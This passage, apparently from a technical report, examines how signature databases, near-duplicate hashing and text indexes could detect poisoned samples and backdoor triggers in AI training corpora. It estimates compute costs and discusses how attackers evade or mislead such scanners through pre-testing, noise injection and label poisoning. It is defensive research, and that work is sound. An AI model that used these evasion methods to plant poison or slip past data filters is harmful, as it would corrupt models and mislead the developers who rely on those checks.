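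In Aho and Corasick's tests on about 150,000 library citations, the old program needed 0.79 hours of computing time for 15 keywords and 1.27 hours for 24. The new program needed 0.18 and 0.21 hours, and spent most of that time reading and unpacking the text.

Adding patterns still makes the tree take up more memory, and computers are slower at using data that doesn't fit in the processor's fastest memory. MITRE D3FEND notes that large signature libraries can slow down scanning.

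The method matches strings even when they aren't whole words. It finds "she" and "hers" in the example sentence, although neither appears there as a word. The library program had the same problem with "ion", which also occurs in "motion", so it let users require a space or punctuation mark on either side of a keyword. A poisoning database would need the same option for short triggers.

### Wildcards, regular expressions and combined rules

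An attacker may use the same trigger in many documents but vary the text around it. In ClamAV's wildcard notation, this pattern finds "quillamp" followed by "soup", with at most 100 bytes between them:

`7175696c6c616d70{-100}736f7570`

ClamAV treats the parts on either side of such a gap as separate strings and requires each to contain at least two consecutive fixed bytes. The scanner can find the fixed strings with a tree like the one above and then check the distance between them.

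An entry can also specify where in a file the pattern must appear. In ClamAV's *Extended signature format*, this can be an exact position, a distance from the end or a range. For example, `10,5` means anywhere from byte 10 to byte 15. Positions are useful for programs, whose formats often put certain information in fixed places. They are less useful for web text, because a longer headline moves everything after it.

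Regular expressions are more flexible still, because one expression can describe many strings. For example, `qui[l1]{2}amp` matches "quillamp" and the three misspellings that replace one or both l's with the digit 1, such as "qui1lamp". These searches can be slow, so ClamAV runs a regular expression only after other patterns in the same rule have matched. If the rule also requires "soup", the scanner can skip the expression for any document without that word.

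The conditions in a rule can be specific. The expression `(0|1|2)>5,2` requires more than five matches from a group of three patterns, with at least two different patterns matched. Cisco Talos's rule for the email worm mentioned earlier requires any one of four patterns for antivirus products, plus a fifth for the code that mails the worm to people in the victim's address book.

Analysts can also keep the part of a rule that changes often in a separate group. ClamAV's documentation gives the example of a phishing email that keeps appearing with new web addresses. The analyst adds each new address to the group and leaves the main rule unchanged. A poisoning database could store a campaign's domains in the same way.

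Combined rules fail if the scanner checks pieces of text that are too small. Developers often cut long documents into sections before training. If "quillamp" lands in one section and "soup" in the next, a rule that requires both will match neither section, although it would have matched the whole document.

### Near matches between documents

The methods so far require at least part of the stored pattern to appear exactly. To find an altered copy of a whole document, the scanner needs a measure of how similar two texts are. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, breaks each text into overlapping sequences of words, which he calls shingles. The resemblance of two documents is the number of different shingles that they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

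resemblance = shared shingles / all different shingles

One of his examples compares "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The texts have seven different three-word shingles between them. They share three, "a rose is", "rose is a" and "is a rose", so their resemblance is 3/7, or about 43%. Comparing single words instead would give 60%.

Longer shingles make the measure more sensitive to changes, because replacing one word changes every shingle that contains it. If the shingles are too short, almost all documents look alike. Shingles can also consist of characters, and *Finding Similar Items* recommends five characters for emails and nine for longer texts such as research articles.

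Comparing the full set of shingles from every document with the full set from every known sample would take too long. MinHash, a method based on Broder's work, replaces each set with a short list of numbers. A program applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, which gives 100 numbers.

For any one hash function, the probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their resemblance. In the rose example, each of the seven shingles is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The documents have the same smallest number only if that shingle is one of the three they share, so the probability is 3/7. The share of the 100 numbers that match therefore estimates the resemblance. For documents with a resemblance of 80%, the estimate is typically off by about four percentage points.

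Broder's original version keeps the smallest results from a single function, but the principle is the same. He considered 100 numbers reasonable and 200 more than enough, and estimated that they would take 300 to 800 bytes per document. He reports a test on more than 30 million web pages that grouped pages if they resembled each other by about 50%. About 5.3 million pages were in groups of identical copies. Another 7 million were in groups that also included altered copies, so exact hashes would have missed many connections.

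The scanner still cannot compare each document's list of numbers with those of millions of known samples one by one, so it uses banding, which divides each list into *b* bands of *r* numbers. A document becomes a candidate if at least one of its bands is identical to the same band of a known sample. Each band needs only an exact lookup, as with a file hash.

If two documents have resemblance *s*, all *r* numbers in a band agree with probability *s^r*. The band differs with probability 1 − *s^r*, and all *b* bands differ with probability (1 − *s^r*)^*b*. The probability that the scanner finds the pair is therefore:

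1 − (1 − *s^r*)^*b*

With 20 bands of five numbers and a resemblance of 80%, a particular band agrees with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. The chance that all 20 differ is 0.672²⁰, or about 0.0004, so the scanner finds the pair 99.96% of the time. The table compares this arrangement with ten bands of ten, which uses the same 100 numbers:

| Resemblance | Found with 20 bands of 5 | Found with 10 bands of 10 |
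|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.006% |
| 60% | 80.2% | 5.9% |
| 80% | 99.96% | 67.9% |

The first arrangement finds nearly all the close copies, but it also selects many documents that are not close. If a million clean documents each had a 30% resemblance to one known sample, it would select about 47,000 of them. The second arrangement would select about 60, but it would miss almost a third of the copies with 80% resemblance.

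The scanner can compare the candidates with the stored sample more carefully and discard the poor matches. Extra candidates then only add scanning time, but this comparison can't recover a copy that banding missed. It therefore makes sense to choose a banding arrangement that lets through more candidates and use a stricter threshold for the comparison.

The second threshold determines the final verdict. A poisoned document of 500 words has 496 five-word shingles if none repeat. If an attacker changes 11 widely spaced words, 55 shingles change, and the resemblance falls to 441/551, or 80%. With 24 such changes, it falls to about 61%. A threshold of 80% therefore allows up to 11 such changes, and a threshold of 60% allows up to 24.

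The lower threshold also flags more clean documents. Suppose 400 of the 500 words are a standard text, such as a software licence, and a clean page of the same length contains the same licence. The two pages share 396 shingles out of 596, a resemblance of 66%. A threshold of 60% would flag the clean page and every other page like it, while a threshold of 80% would flag none. Removing standard texts before computing the shingles would help more than moving the threshold.

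In some cases no useful threshold exists. If an attacker inserts one rare word into a 200-word film review, the poisoned version still has a 96% resemblance to the original, so a scanner that tolerates even modest changes will flag the clean review as well as the poisoned one.

Resemblance also works poorly for a short passage on a long page. If a 1,000-word page includes a known 100-word sample, the sample contributes only 96 of the page's 996 shingles, so the resemblance is below 10%. For such cases, Broder proposed a second measure called containment, the share of the sample's shingles that appear on the page, which here is 100%. But estimating containment requires a list of numbers that grows with the document, and Broder warns that the estimates are unreliable when a very short text is inside a much longer one.

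Both measures compare wording and ignore meaning, so they fail on a sample that someone has thoroughly reworded.

### Perceptual hashes of images

Developers usually resize pictures before training an image model, so an exact hash no longer matches. A perceptual hash is instead computed from what the picture looks like. PhotoDNA, the Microsoft tool that Thiel used on LAION-5B, uses perceptual hashes.

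One common method, pHash, shrinks the picture to a small grey square, which removes differences in size and colour. It then measures 64 broad patterns of light and dark, such as a gradual change from left to right. For each pattern, it records a 1 if the value is above the median and a 0 otherwise, which produces a 64-bit hash. Most of these bits usually stay the same if someone resizes the picture or saves it again.

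The scanner compares two hashes by their Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. For example, `af2ad01ed42993c7` and `af2ad01ed42993c4` differ only in the last character. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 4 is 0100, so the distance is 2.

The permitted distance is again a threshold, and the number of accidental matches rises steeply with it. Suppose that a database of one million hashes meets the 5.8 billion pictures of LAION-5B, and that the hashes of unrelated pictures are completely random. The expected number of accidental matches would be:

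| Maximum distance | Expected accidental matches |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | about 210 |
| 8 | about 1.6 million |

Real pictures would probably do worse, because many of them look alike. Logos and product photographs on a white background are obvious examples.

ClamAV has supported image hashes similar to pHash since version 0.105. According to its documentation, it accepts only a distance of 0 as of version 1.5, so it can recognise an altered picture only if all 64 bits of the picture's hash stay the same. Its hashes also may not match those from other tools, according to the same documentation, so anyone sharing a database must specify the exact program that produces the hashes.

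Because perceptual hashes ignore small changes, they may not distinguish a poisoned picture from the original. The altered dog picture in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment would probably have a perceptual hash close or identical to the original's, so a database entry for it would flag both. Perceptual hashes can also miss poisoned pictures that share a small trigger patch. The hash describes the whole scene, so a hash of one picture with the patch will not match a different picture with the same patch.

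### Similarity digests of files

Similarity digests extend near matching to files of any kind. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest adapting them from malware analysis to datasets and models. One method they mention, TLSH, moves a five-byte window through the file, sorts the three-byte combinations inside the window into 128 groups and counts how many fall into each. The digest then records which quarter of all the counts each group's count falls in.

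A TLSH digest is short. For example, metalookup, a service for looking up files by their hashes, lists a 72-character digest for a 24,462-byte page of an old ClamAV manual. Comparing two digests gives a distance, which is 0 if the digests are identical and higher for files whose counts differ more. A small edit moves few groups into a different quarter, so the distance stays low. Very short files do not contain enough data for a digest.

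Unlike an exact hash, a similarity digest could recognise a poisoned dataset after someone has added a few rows. The scanner would have to decompress the file first, since a small change to the data can alter much of a compressed archive. A low distance could also be misleading, because a clean dataset will have almost the same digest as a copy in which an attacker has changed ten rows out of a million. Krawczyk and colleagues recommend combining exact lookups with similarity searches. For datasets, a developer could use similarity matches to decide which files to examine, then use entries for individual samples to identify the poisoned rows.

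## Speed and cost on a training corpus

Searching a training corpus for known strings takes little compute compared with training a model on it. Some of the most detailed figures come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon from the training data, so that language models would know less about the subject. The project was not looking for poison, so its results are evidence of how much compute a search takes, not of how many attacks it would catch.

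### A word list for 410 million documents

The researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract specialist terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. They dropped terms that were too common in other biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A program then searched about 410 million documents (roughly 500 billion tokens) and flagged those that contained at least two of the terms. The search ran on ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines because each document can be checked separately. It passed 91.58% of the documents without further review, leaving about 35 million that could go to a slower, more thorough classifier.

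O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on scientific papers and on versions rewritten as articles, lectures and exams. Recall was 98% and precision was 58%. On a second test set, which also included web pages, recall was again 98% but precision fell to 44%.

The second test is weak evidence about recall on the web, because the researchers took the added pages from documents that the list had already flagged, which excluded any relevant page that the list had missed. The papers in both tests were also of the same kind as those that supplied the terms, so recall on ordinary web pages may well be lower than 98%.

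Precision was lower on the web than in the tests. Llama classified about 75,000 of the flagged web pages, and by the researchers' counts only about 11% were on the subject. A developer who deleted every page the list flagged would mostly delete harmless text.

### Checking only the flagged documents

The classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, reads each flagged document and estimates the probability that it is on the subject. With the threshold at 50%, the list and the classifier together removed 0.94% of the documents, compared with 8.42% for the list alone.

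O'Brien and colleagues found that training one model took 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations and that the filtering pipeline added 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83%. About 70% of the added operations went on preparing the classifier, which a developer would not have to repeat for the next corpus. The figure excludes the word search, which the researchers considered to take extremely little computation in comparison.

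Running the classifier on the flagged documents from the main training corpus took 6.92 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.22% of training. Without the list, the classifier would have had to read every document. If the flagged documents were of average length, that would have taken:

6.92 × 10¹⁹ / 0.0842 ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 2.6% of training

The list therefore cut the cost of this step to about a twelfth. This assumes that flagged documents are of average length, which is doubtful because a long document has more chances to contain two of the terms. If flagged documents were twice as long as average, classifying everything would have cost only 1.3%. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study of multi-stage filters, avoids this assumption by adding up each document's cost separately.

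Operations are also an incomplete measure of cost. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, the graphics processors (GPUs) that the team also used for training. That is about 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of the 15,632 that O'Brien and colleagues report for training one model. The GPUs must have run far below their training speed, perhaps because they were often waiting for data. A developer who rents GPUs by the hour would pay for this lost time too.

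In general, if the list costs *a* per document, the classifier costs *b* and the list flags a fraction *f*, the average cost per document is:

cost = *a* + *f* × *b*

This design saves a lot when *f* is small and *b* is much larger than *a*. It matters less for larger models, because the training cost per token grows with model size and the cost of classifying does not. For a model ten times as large trained on the same text, classifying every document would cost about 0.26% of training instead of 2.6%, so a developer might do without the list.

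### Documents that never reach the classifier

A classifier placed after the list cannot recover poisoned documents that the list missed. The pipeline's recall is therefore the list's recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on flagged documents. If the list catches 98% of poisoned documents and the classifier confirms 95% of those, the pipeline catches 93%. The list's recall on a novel attack is zero, so a better classifier does not help.

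This order therefore suits a developer who wants fewer false alarms from known signatures. Finding new attacks requires also running a detector on the documents that match no signature. Almost all documents in a corpus would fall into that group, so this takes nearly as much compute as classifying everything.

In the first stage of He and colleagues' method, a small language model gives each answer a confidence score. Any document that scores below a threshold goes to a check that takes more compute, and the developer can raise the threshold to send more documents to that check. An exact signature has no such setting, because a document either contains the string or does not.

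They also estimate the errors of the whole pipeline by giving a random sample of documents to their most capable model. This works for common errors but poorly for rare poison. If 400 documents in a corpus of 410 million were poisoned, a random sample of one million would contain about one of them.

A faster classifier could make it practical to check an entire training corpus. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for preparing web text and compares two kinds of classifier on 100 billion tokens. FastText, which judges a text by its words and short word sequences, took 30 minutes. A BERT model with 110 million parameters, which takes more account of context, took 1,290 minutes, or 43 times as long. Both classifiers judged text quality, and a classifier that does this well may be no good at recognising poison.

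### Blocking web addresses

Checking a document's web address takes even less computation, because the scanner does not need to read the text. FLUX begins with a blocklist of domains maintained by a university in Toulouse, which Gowtham and colleagues use mainly against adult content. In a sample of 10,000 Common Crawl files, the blocklist removed 12,057 documents containing about 16.8 million tokens. Three filters that look for particular words in the address removed another 3,284 documents.

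The researchers give the blocklist's share as 0.26% of all tokens, but their own counts, 16.8 million of the sample's 424.9 billion tokens, put it at about 0.004%. By comparison, the language filter in the same pipeline set aside 81% of the tokens because they were not in English.

The blocklist is a small part of a filtering stage that already takes little compute. All 13 steps together took 47.3 CPU-hours per terabyte of text, compared with 296.4 for the filtering stage of DCLM, another well-known pipeline, on the same type of machine. A developer who already runs such a pipeline could add a list of poisoned domains with almost no extra compute. The low removal rate is not a measure of how useful that list would be, since a poisoning campaign may need only a few documents.

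FLUX also searches for known text. Before training, Gowtham and colleagues compared about 62 million documents with the questions from nine tests for AI models and removed the 243 documents that shared word sequences with them. A scanner could use the same method with poisoned samples in place of the test questions.

### How long a full scan would take

*Deterministic vs. Non Deterministic Finite Automata in Automata Processing* (Siddique, Tracy and colleagues, 2022) measured the speed of Hyperscan, a program originally developed at Intel that searches for many patterns in one pass. On a desktop processor, it checked data against about 33,000 ClamAV patterns at 0.78 gigabytes per second (6.245 gigabits per second).

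For the corpus, take DCLM-baseline, the public collection of web text that the DCLM pipeline produced. It contains about 3.8 trillion tokens and, according to Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, takes up 16.666 terabytes. At the measured speed, one desktop processor would need:

16,666 GB / 0.78 GB per second ≈ 21,400 seconds, or about 5.9 hours

A hundred such machines could finish in under four minutes. This estimate rests on several assumptions:

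- The text is already decompressed and normalised.
- The poisoning signatures are similar to ClamAV's in number and complexity. Near matching would take additional time.
- The storage can deliver the text fast enough. Xu and colleagues used cloud disks that could read 1.2 gigabytes per second, and Khan (2026), in *Cascade*, measured 6.7 on a solid-state drive. Either could supply one desktop processor, but a hundred machines would need to read from many drives at once.
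- Few patterns match.

The last assumption makes the most difference. Siddique and colleagues found that Hyperscan slows down sharply when the data matches many patterns. With rules from Snort, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic, it ran at 0.359 gigabits per second, and scanning the same corpus at that speed would take 4.3 days. In a test called Brill, the speed fell to 0.007 gigabits per second, and the scan would take 220 days.

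Signatures for rare triggers such as "quillamp" should run near the fast end of the range. Rules that match ordinary text or code, such as the one for web requests that skip the identity check, could slow the scan considerably, and overly broad ones also produce false positives.

The fast estimate is still small compared with the filtering that developers already do. At FLUX's rate, filtering DCLM-baseline would take about 790 CPU-hours. The desktop processor in the Hyperscan test can run eight threads at once. If the test used all eight, and each thread counts as one CPU, the signature scan would take 47 CPU-hours, adding about 6% to the CPU time for filtering.

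### Searching old data again

Each time a signature is added, the developer must search the old data again, because a corpus that passed earlier scans may contain poison that matches the new signature. Searching for one new string takes about as long as searching for thousands, since the scanner still has to read the whole corpus.

If a poisoning database were updated every day, as ClamAV's is, scanning DCLM-baseline after each update would take one desktop processor about six hours a day. Scanning weekly would reduce this to about six hours a week, but the developer might not check the old data against a new signature for up to a week. The processing time is manageable for one corpus, but it grows with every older version and separate dataset the developer keeps.

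New data can be checked as it arrives. *FluxSieve* (Vogel, Henning and Ertl, 2026) does this for logs, the records that computer systems keep of their own activity. It uses Hyperscan to check each record against the full set of patterns and stores the results with the record, so later searches do not have to repeat the work. When the patterns change, the system prepares the new set in the background and switches to it without stopping.

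If the scan log for a training corpus records the version of the signature database used, a developer can see that a document collected in March passed the March signatures but still needs to be checked against those added in April.

A match found after training has finished is of limited use, because deleting the poisoned document from the corpus does not remove its effect on the model. But the developer can use the match to identify which models trained on the document, then test those models for the backdoor or keep the document out of the next training run.

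### Using a text index instead

A developer who expects to search the same corpus often can build an index in advance. *Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the sentence "to be or not to be", with its words numbered from 1 to 6, the list looks like this:

```
6   be
2   be or not to be
4   not to be
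3   or not to be
5   to be
1   to be or not to be
```

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To find "to be", a program looks at the middle of the list, decides which half could contain the phrase, and repeats this with that half. Because each step halves the number of entries left, searching a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 40 steps, and doubling the corpus adds one. *Infini-gram* reports an average of less than 20 milliseconds to count the occurrences of a phrase in a corpus of that size.

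The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its entry in the list. For DCLM-baseline, that would be about 27 terabytes. Xu and colleagues built a compressed version, infini-gram mini, which takes 7.5 terabytes for the same corpus but is slower to search. It counts a short string in up to 0.4 seconds and a string of length 1,000 in about 25 seconds. Retrieving part of a matching document takes a few seconds more.

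*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) is designed for fast searches rather than a small index. It keeps a small summary of the index in memory, so each search for an exact string needs to read the disk only once. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index took up 21.6 terabytes, and 95% of these searches took no more than 0.34 milliseconds.

The table compares these indexes with the estimated scan on one desktop processor. The times for 33,000 strings assume the program looks them up one at a time at the speeds above.

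| | Full scan | Infini-gram mini | SoftMatcha 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tokens in the corpus | 3.8 trillion | 3.8 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Storage for the index | none | 7.5 TB | 21.6 TB |
| Search for one short string | 5.9 hours | up to 0.4 seconds | 0.34 milliseconds |
| Search for 33,000 short strings | 5.9 hours | up to 3.7 hours | about 11 seconds |

Building the index can take much more computing time than scanning. Infini-gram mini took 12.6 days to index DCLM-baseline on a machine with 128 CPUs, or about 38,700 CPU-hours. At 47 CPU-hours per scan, that is enough for more than 800 full scans, or one a day for over two years. An index built only to check new signatures would therefore save waiting time but probably not computing time.

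Newer methods could shorten indexing time. Khan used a graphics processor to build a suffix array for C4, a web corpus of 198 billion tokens, in 23 minutes. Infini-gram's own program took 104 minutes on the same server. If a developer divided DCLM-baseline into 19 parts of about that size, Khan's method would need roughly seven hours, assuming the speed stayed the same and the server had enough storage.

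Khan points out that a developer must build a new index for every new crawl, filter or tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). If the developer only adds documents, a separate index of the additions is enough because *Infini-gram* can combine several indexes, but each search must then cover all of them.

An ordinary suffix array finds only exact strings. For a rule with wildcards or a regular expression, it can at best narrow down the documents that a scanner must check. The developer must also normalise the text before building the index, because the index keeps the text as it was when the index was built.

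Exact searches can still find altered copies of a document if a program looks up the document's shingles, the overlapping pieces used in near matching. Xu and colleagues searched for 50-character pieces to find test questions in web text, and classified a question as "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appeared somewhere in the corpus. Checking a 500-word poisoned document this way would take nearly 500 searches. The matching pieces might also come from different pages, so someone would have to check whether any single page contained most of them.

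## Repeatable verdicts and their drawbacks

Signature matching is deterministic: it gives the same verdict every time someone repeats the scan under the same conditions. In symbols:

verdict = *f*(*x*, *D*, *n*, *e*)

Here *x* is the sample, *D* is the version of the database, *n* is the normalisation and *e* is the engine (the program that does the matching). If all four are the same, a scan next year will flag the same documents as a scan today.

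The engine's settings count as part of *e*. In 2010 a faulty McAfee antivirus update disabled computers around the world, but eWeek's *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* reported that companies with one scanning option switched off were unaffected. Time limits matter too, because the scan of a long document may time out on a slow computer but finish on a fast one. VirusTotal checks files with many antivirus products, and *File Analyses*, part of its documentation, lists timeouts separately from scans that found nothing. A corpus scanner should do the same, or unfinished documents will pass as clean. For near matching with MinHash, the developer must also save the choice of hash functions, since a different set can select different candidates.

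### Tracing and reversing a removal

To repeat a scan, a developer needs the same version of the database that the first scan used. ClamAV gives each database file a version number and a build time. For example, an older manual lists version 45 of the main database, built on 9 December 2007 with 169,676 signatures. A developer who keeps the original corpus, the database and the software can rebuild the cleaned dataset exactly, and an outside researcher with the same files can check the result.

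The log should contain everything needed to repeat one verdict. The invented one-line entry shown earlier for the "quillamp" page leaves out the normalisation and the engine, so a fuller version might look like this:

```
document:       page 48213
document hash:  9f2c…07e1
verdict:        flagged
entry:          Trigger.Quillamp, revision 2
position:       character 11
database:       2026-12-01
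normalisation:  html-to-text 1.4
engine:         scanner 3.2, default settings
action:         moved to quarantine
```

The document hash confirms that a later scan is checking the same page. The entry's name gives the reason for the removal, so a developer can answer a website owner who asks why a page is missing from the dataset.

Determinism also makes updates easy to test. If a developer scans the same documents with the old and new databases and changes nothing else, every difference in the verdicts comes from the entries that changed. Suppose the new version flags 2,400 more documents, and 2,350 of them match one new entry. An analyst can read a few dozen of those 2,350 and withdraw the entry if they turn out to be clean.

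If a bad entry gets through, the developer can switch it off and keep the rest of the database. ClamAV users do this by adding the signature's name to a local list. If they also store a hash of the entry, ClamAV starts using the signature again once the entry changes, for instance because an analyst has corrected it.

The log then shows which documents to restore, if the developer has kept them. ClamAV's *Interpreting Scan Alerts FAQ* advises users not to delete a flagged file immediately, because the alert may be false. If the scanner stops at the first match, restored documents need another scan because they may also match other entries. A model that finished training without these documents will still lack whatever it could have learned from them.

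### How learned detectors compare

A learned detector will also normally give a document the same score each time if its weights, settings, software and hardware stay the same. Some detectors use a language model that chooses its words partly at random, so they may flag a page on one run and pass it on the next, but developers can often switch off this randomness. Changing the threshold also changes verdicts, but predictably, since lowering it can only add flags.

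The effects of retraining are harder to predict because it can change all the weights at once. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained malware detectors on manipulated data and reversed their verdicts on most of 60 chosen files without changing the files. The detectors' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so a test of overall accuracy would probably not have revealed the problem. This was a deliberate attack, and ordinary retraining may have a much smaller effect.

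A developer can save each version of a learned detector and compare their verdicts, just as with two versions of a signature database. But the cause of a bad verdict is hard to find, because a score of 0.93 does not identify a pattern that someone could look up and remove. The developer may have to go back to the previous model and lose the newer one's improvements. Detectors that group similar documents can be even less stable, because a verdict may depend on which other documents are in the scan.

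### The same mistake on every machine

Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong. If an entry matches a clean file, every scanner that uses the entry in the same way will flag every copy of that file.

On 21 April 2010, an entry for a virus called W32/Wecorl.a in version 5958 of McAfee's database also matched `svchost.exe`, a file that Windows needs. Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3 kept restarting and lost their network connections. The alert named the file, the supposed virus, and the versions of the engine and the database, so the cause was easy to identify.

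Repairing the damage was much harder. Many companies used a central McAfee tool to distribute updates. According to Bruneau, the tool apparently helped the bad update spread faster, but it could not reverse the update on computers that had lost their connection.

McAfee released a corrected database the same day. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* reports McAfee's estimate that the problem affected less than 0.5% of its business customers, while others guessed that it had hit as many as 300,000 computers. The head of another technology company expected each repair to take about 30 minutes. At that rate, repairing 300,000 computers would take about 150,000 hours.

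McAfee had tested the update. In AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010), an executive blamed a recent change to the company's testing system. Customers can add their own safeguard by installing each update on a few computers first. One reader commented under Bruneau's report that this had worked well for their organisation.

A similar mistake in a training corpus would be less obvious. Suppose an analyst mistook the licence text in Poison Fountain's output for a sign of poison and stored a sentence of it as a signature. If 2% of the files in a collection of 100 million programs contained that sentence, the scanner would remove two million files, nearly all of them clean. Training would still run normally, but the model might be worse at the kinds of programming those files covered.

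Other developers using the same database would lose the same files, so their models could share the weakness. Developers who each built their own detector would probably make different mistakes. But one correction to a shared database would fix the problem for everyone who still had the original data.

To catch the worst cases, the scanner could stop when a single entry flags more than, say, one document in 100,000, and wait for a person to review that entry. The licence entry would exceed this limit by a factor of 2,000. The limit would still miss a mistaken entry that matched only a few hundred pages in a rare language.

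### Attackers can run the same scan

Anyone with a copy of the database and the scanner can check a document before publishing it. The scan is deterministic, so the result will match the developer's if both use the same version and settings. An attacker can discard or change anything the scanner flags, and the developer never sees the failed attempts.

Malware authors have paid for such tests. On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Finnish and Dutch police seized four domains and their server, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes AVCheck, one of the services taken offline, as among the largest that let criminals test whether antivirus programs would detect their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus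 Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* covers an earlier service of this kind.

Criminals paid AVCheck to test their files discreetly instead of uploading them to VirusTotal. VirusTotal keeps every file, as heise's *Operation Endgame* explains, so a malware author who tests a program there also gives defenders a sample of it.

Keeping the signatures secret makes such tests harder. Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues note in *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures* (2005) that companies selling systems to detect network attacks usually do not publish their signatures for this reason. But AVCheck's customers did not need the signatures, because a verdict was enough.

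Secrecy might work better for training data than for antivirus software. An attacker can buy an antivirus product and test files on it, whereas an AI developer can scan a corpus privately and doesn't have to tell website owners which pages it removed. The attacker could still learn some verdicts if the developer published the cleaned dataset, and sharing the database with other companies would make a leak more likely. Even if the developer distributed only hashes of poisoned documents, an attacker could test a document in advance by computing its hash and looking it up. A secret database also prevents outsiders from reproducing the scan.

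Learned detectors have a similar weakness, since an attacker with a copy of the model can test documents against it in the same way.

Mutz and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows a signature can trigger it to overwhelm a detector with false alarms. Similarly, someone could post "quillamp" in the comments under a newspaper's articles so that developers would remove the articles from a corpus. Developers could limit this damage by deleting only the matching comment.

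### Misleading an automatic signature generator

Attackers may also be able to influence what goes into the database. Polygraph, the worm-signature generator mentioned earlier, looked for strings that samples of suspicious network traffic had in common. Its designers reported that it still worked when 80% of the samples had nothing to do with the worm. In *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed that irrelevant samples designed to mislead Polygraph could prevent it from producing useful signatures when they made up 50% of the total.

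More careful selection of samples would help against that attack, but *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that Polygraph could fail even if every sample really came from the worm. Suppose the first poisoned pages to reach an analyst all contain "quillamp" and "marmalade". Only "quillamp" is the trigger, but a program that stores everything the pages have in common will require both words, so it will not match a later page that contains only "quillamp".

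Newsome and colleagues estimated the effect in a simulation with one million vulnerable computers and a detector that monitored 1,000 internet addresses. Between one captured sample and the next, the worm infected about a thousandth of the vulnerable computers it had not yet reached. If the signature blocks nothing until the detector has collected *s* samples, the share infected by then is approximately:

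1 − (1 − 1/1000)^*s*

The researchers assumed that Polygraph would normally need five samples, by which time the worm would have infected about 0.5% of the computers. When the worm carried 400 misleading strings, Polygraph needed 400 samples to eliminate them all, and by then the worm had infected 33% of the computers. Real results could be worse, because the simulation assumed every new signature reached all computers instantly.

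A similar system, Hamsa, resisted the attack better because it stopped adding strings once a signature produced few enough false positives. In one version of the attack, Hamsa's signature missed 5% of worm samples after 100 training samples, compared with 70% for Polygraph's.

An attacker may instead want the generator to block harmless material. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, call this an "allergy attack", because the defence harms the system it should protect.

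Newsome and colleagues suggest three defences. The first two are to use learning methods with a proven limit on how many mistakes an attacker can cause, and to obtain samples that the attacker did not create. The third is to find out which parts of a sample cause the harm, for example by monitoring a vulnerable program during an attack. For poisoned text, that could mean training one model with "marmalade" in the documents and another without it, which would usually cost too much. An analyst who already knows the trigger can leave "marmalade" out of the signature.

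### Copying other companies' verdicts

A database can also acquire bad entries from other databases. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which ten harmless files were reported to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies were flagging them, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015).

Another company, Dr.Web, sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the staff that the files were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them. A week later, half of the products did, although Dr.Web had never called the files malicious.

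Someone later exploited this kind of weakness. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters story, reports that Microsoft's antivirus program began quarantining harmless printer software in March 2013. Someone had added malicious code to a copy of the software, and the genuine version looked so similar that the program flagged it too. Microsoft eventually found thousands of good files altered in this way. The headline refers to an allegation by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, which the company denied, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case.

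One remedy is for each company to analyse a file itself before adding an entry, then test the entry on clean files. Dr.Web's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that even his company had some false positives, because nobody can collect every clean file. Independent checks would be harder for a shared poisoning database, because there is no quick way to confirm that a document is poisoned. Each entry should at least record who confirmed the poison and how, so that ten companies copying one report do not look like ten separate confirmations.

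### Antivirus verdicts as training labels

Errors can also spread from signatures to learned detectors. Developers of learned malware detectors often use antivirus verdicts to label their training data, because checking the files by hand would take too long. Yang and colleagues altered Windows programs so that the antivirus verdicts changed but the input to a learned detector would stay almost the same. On average, they changed about nine bytes per million to make malware pass as clean. This worked on 91% of the malware files, averaged across 13 antivirus products. They also made clean programs look malicious to ten of the products, with an average success rate of 86%.

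They then tested eight learned detectors, using about 241,000 programs. For each of 30 malicious and 30 clean programs, they added altered copies with the wrong labels to the training data. After retraining, they checked whether the detectors misclassified the original programs. In one set of tests, the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone. In the other, a file counted as malicious if any of the 13 products flagged it.

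| Altered copies per program | Originals misclassified, Defender labels | Originals misclassified, labels from 13 products |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 90.6% | 82.1% |
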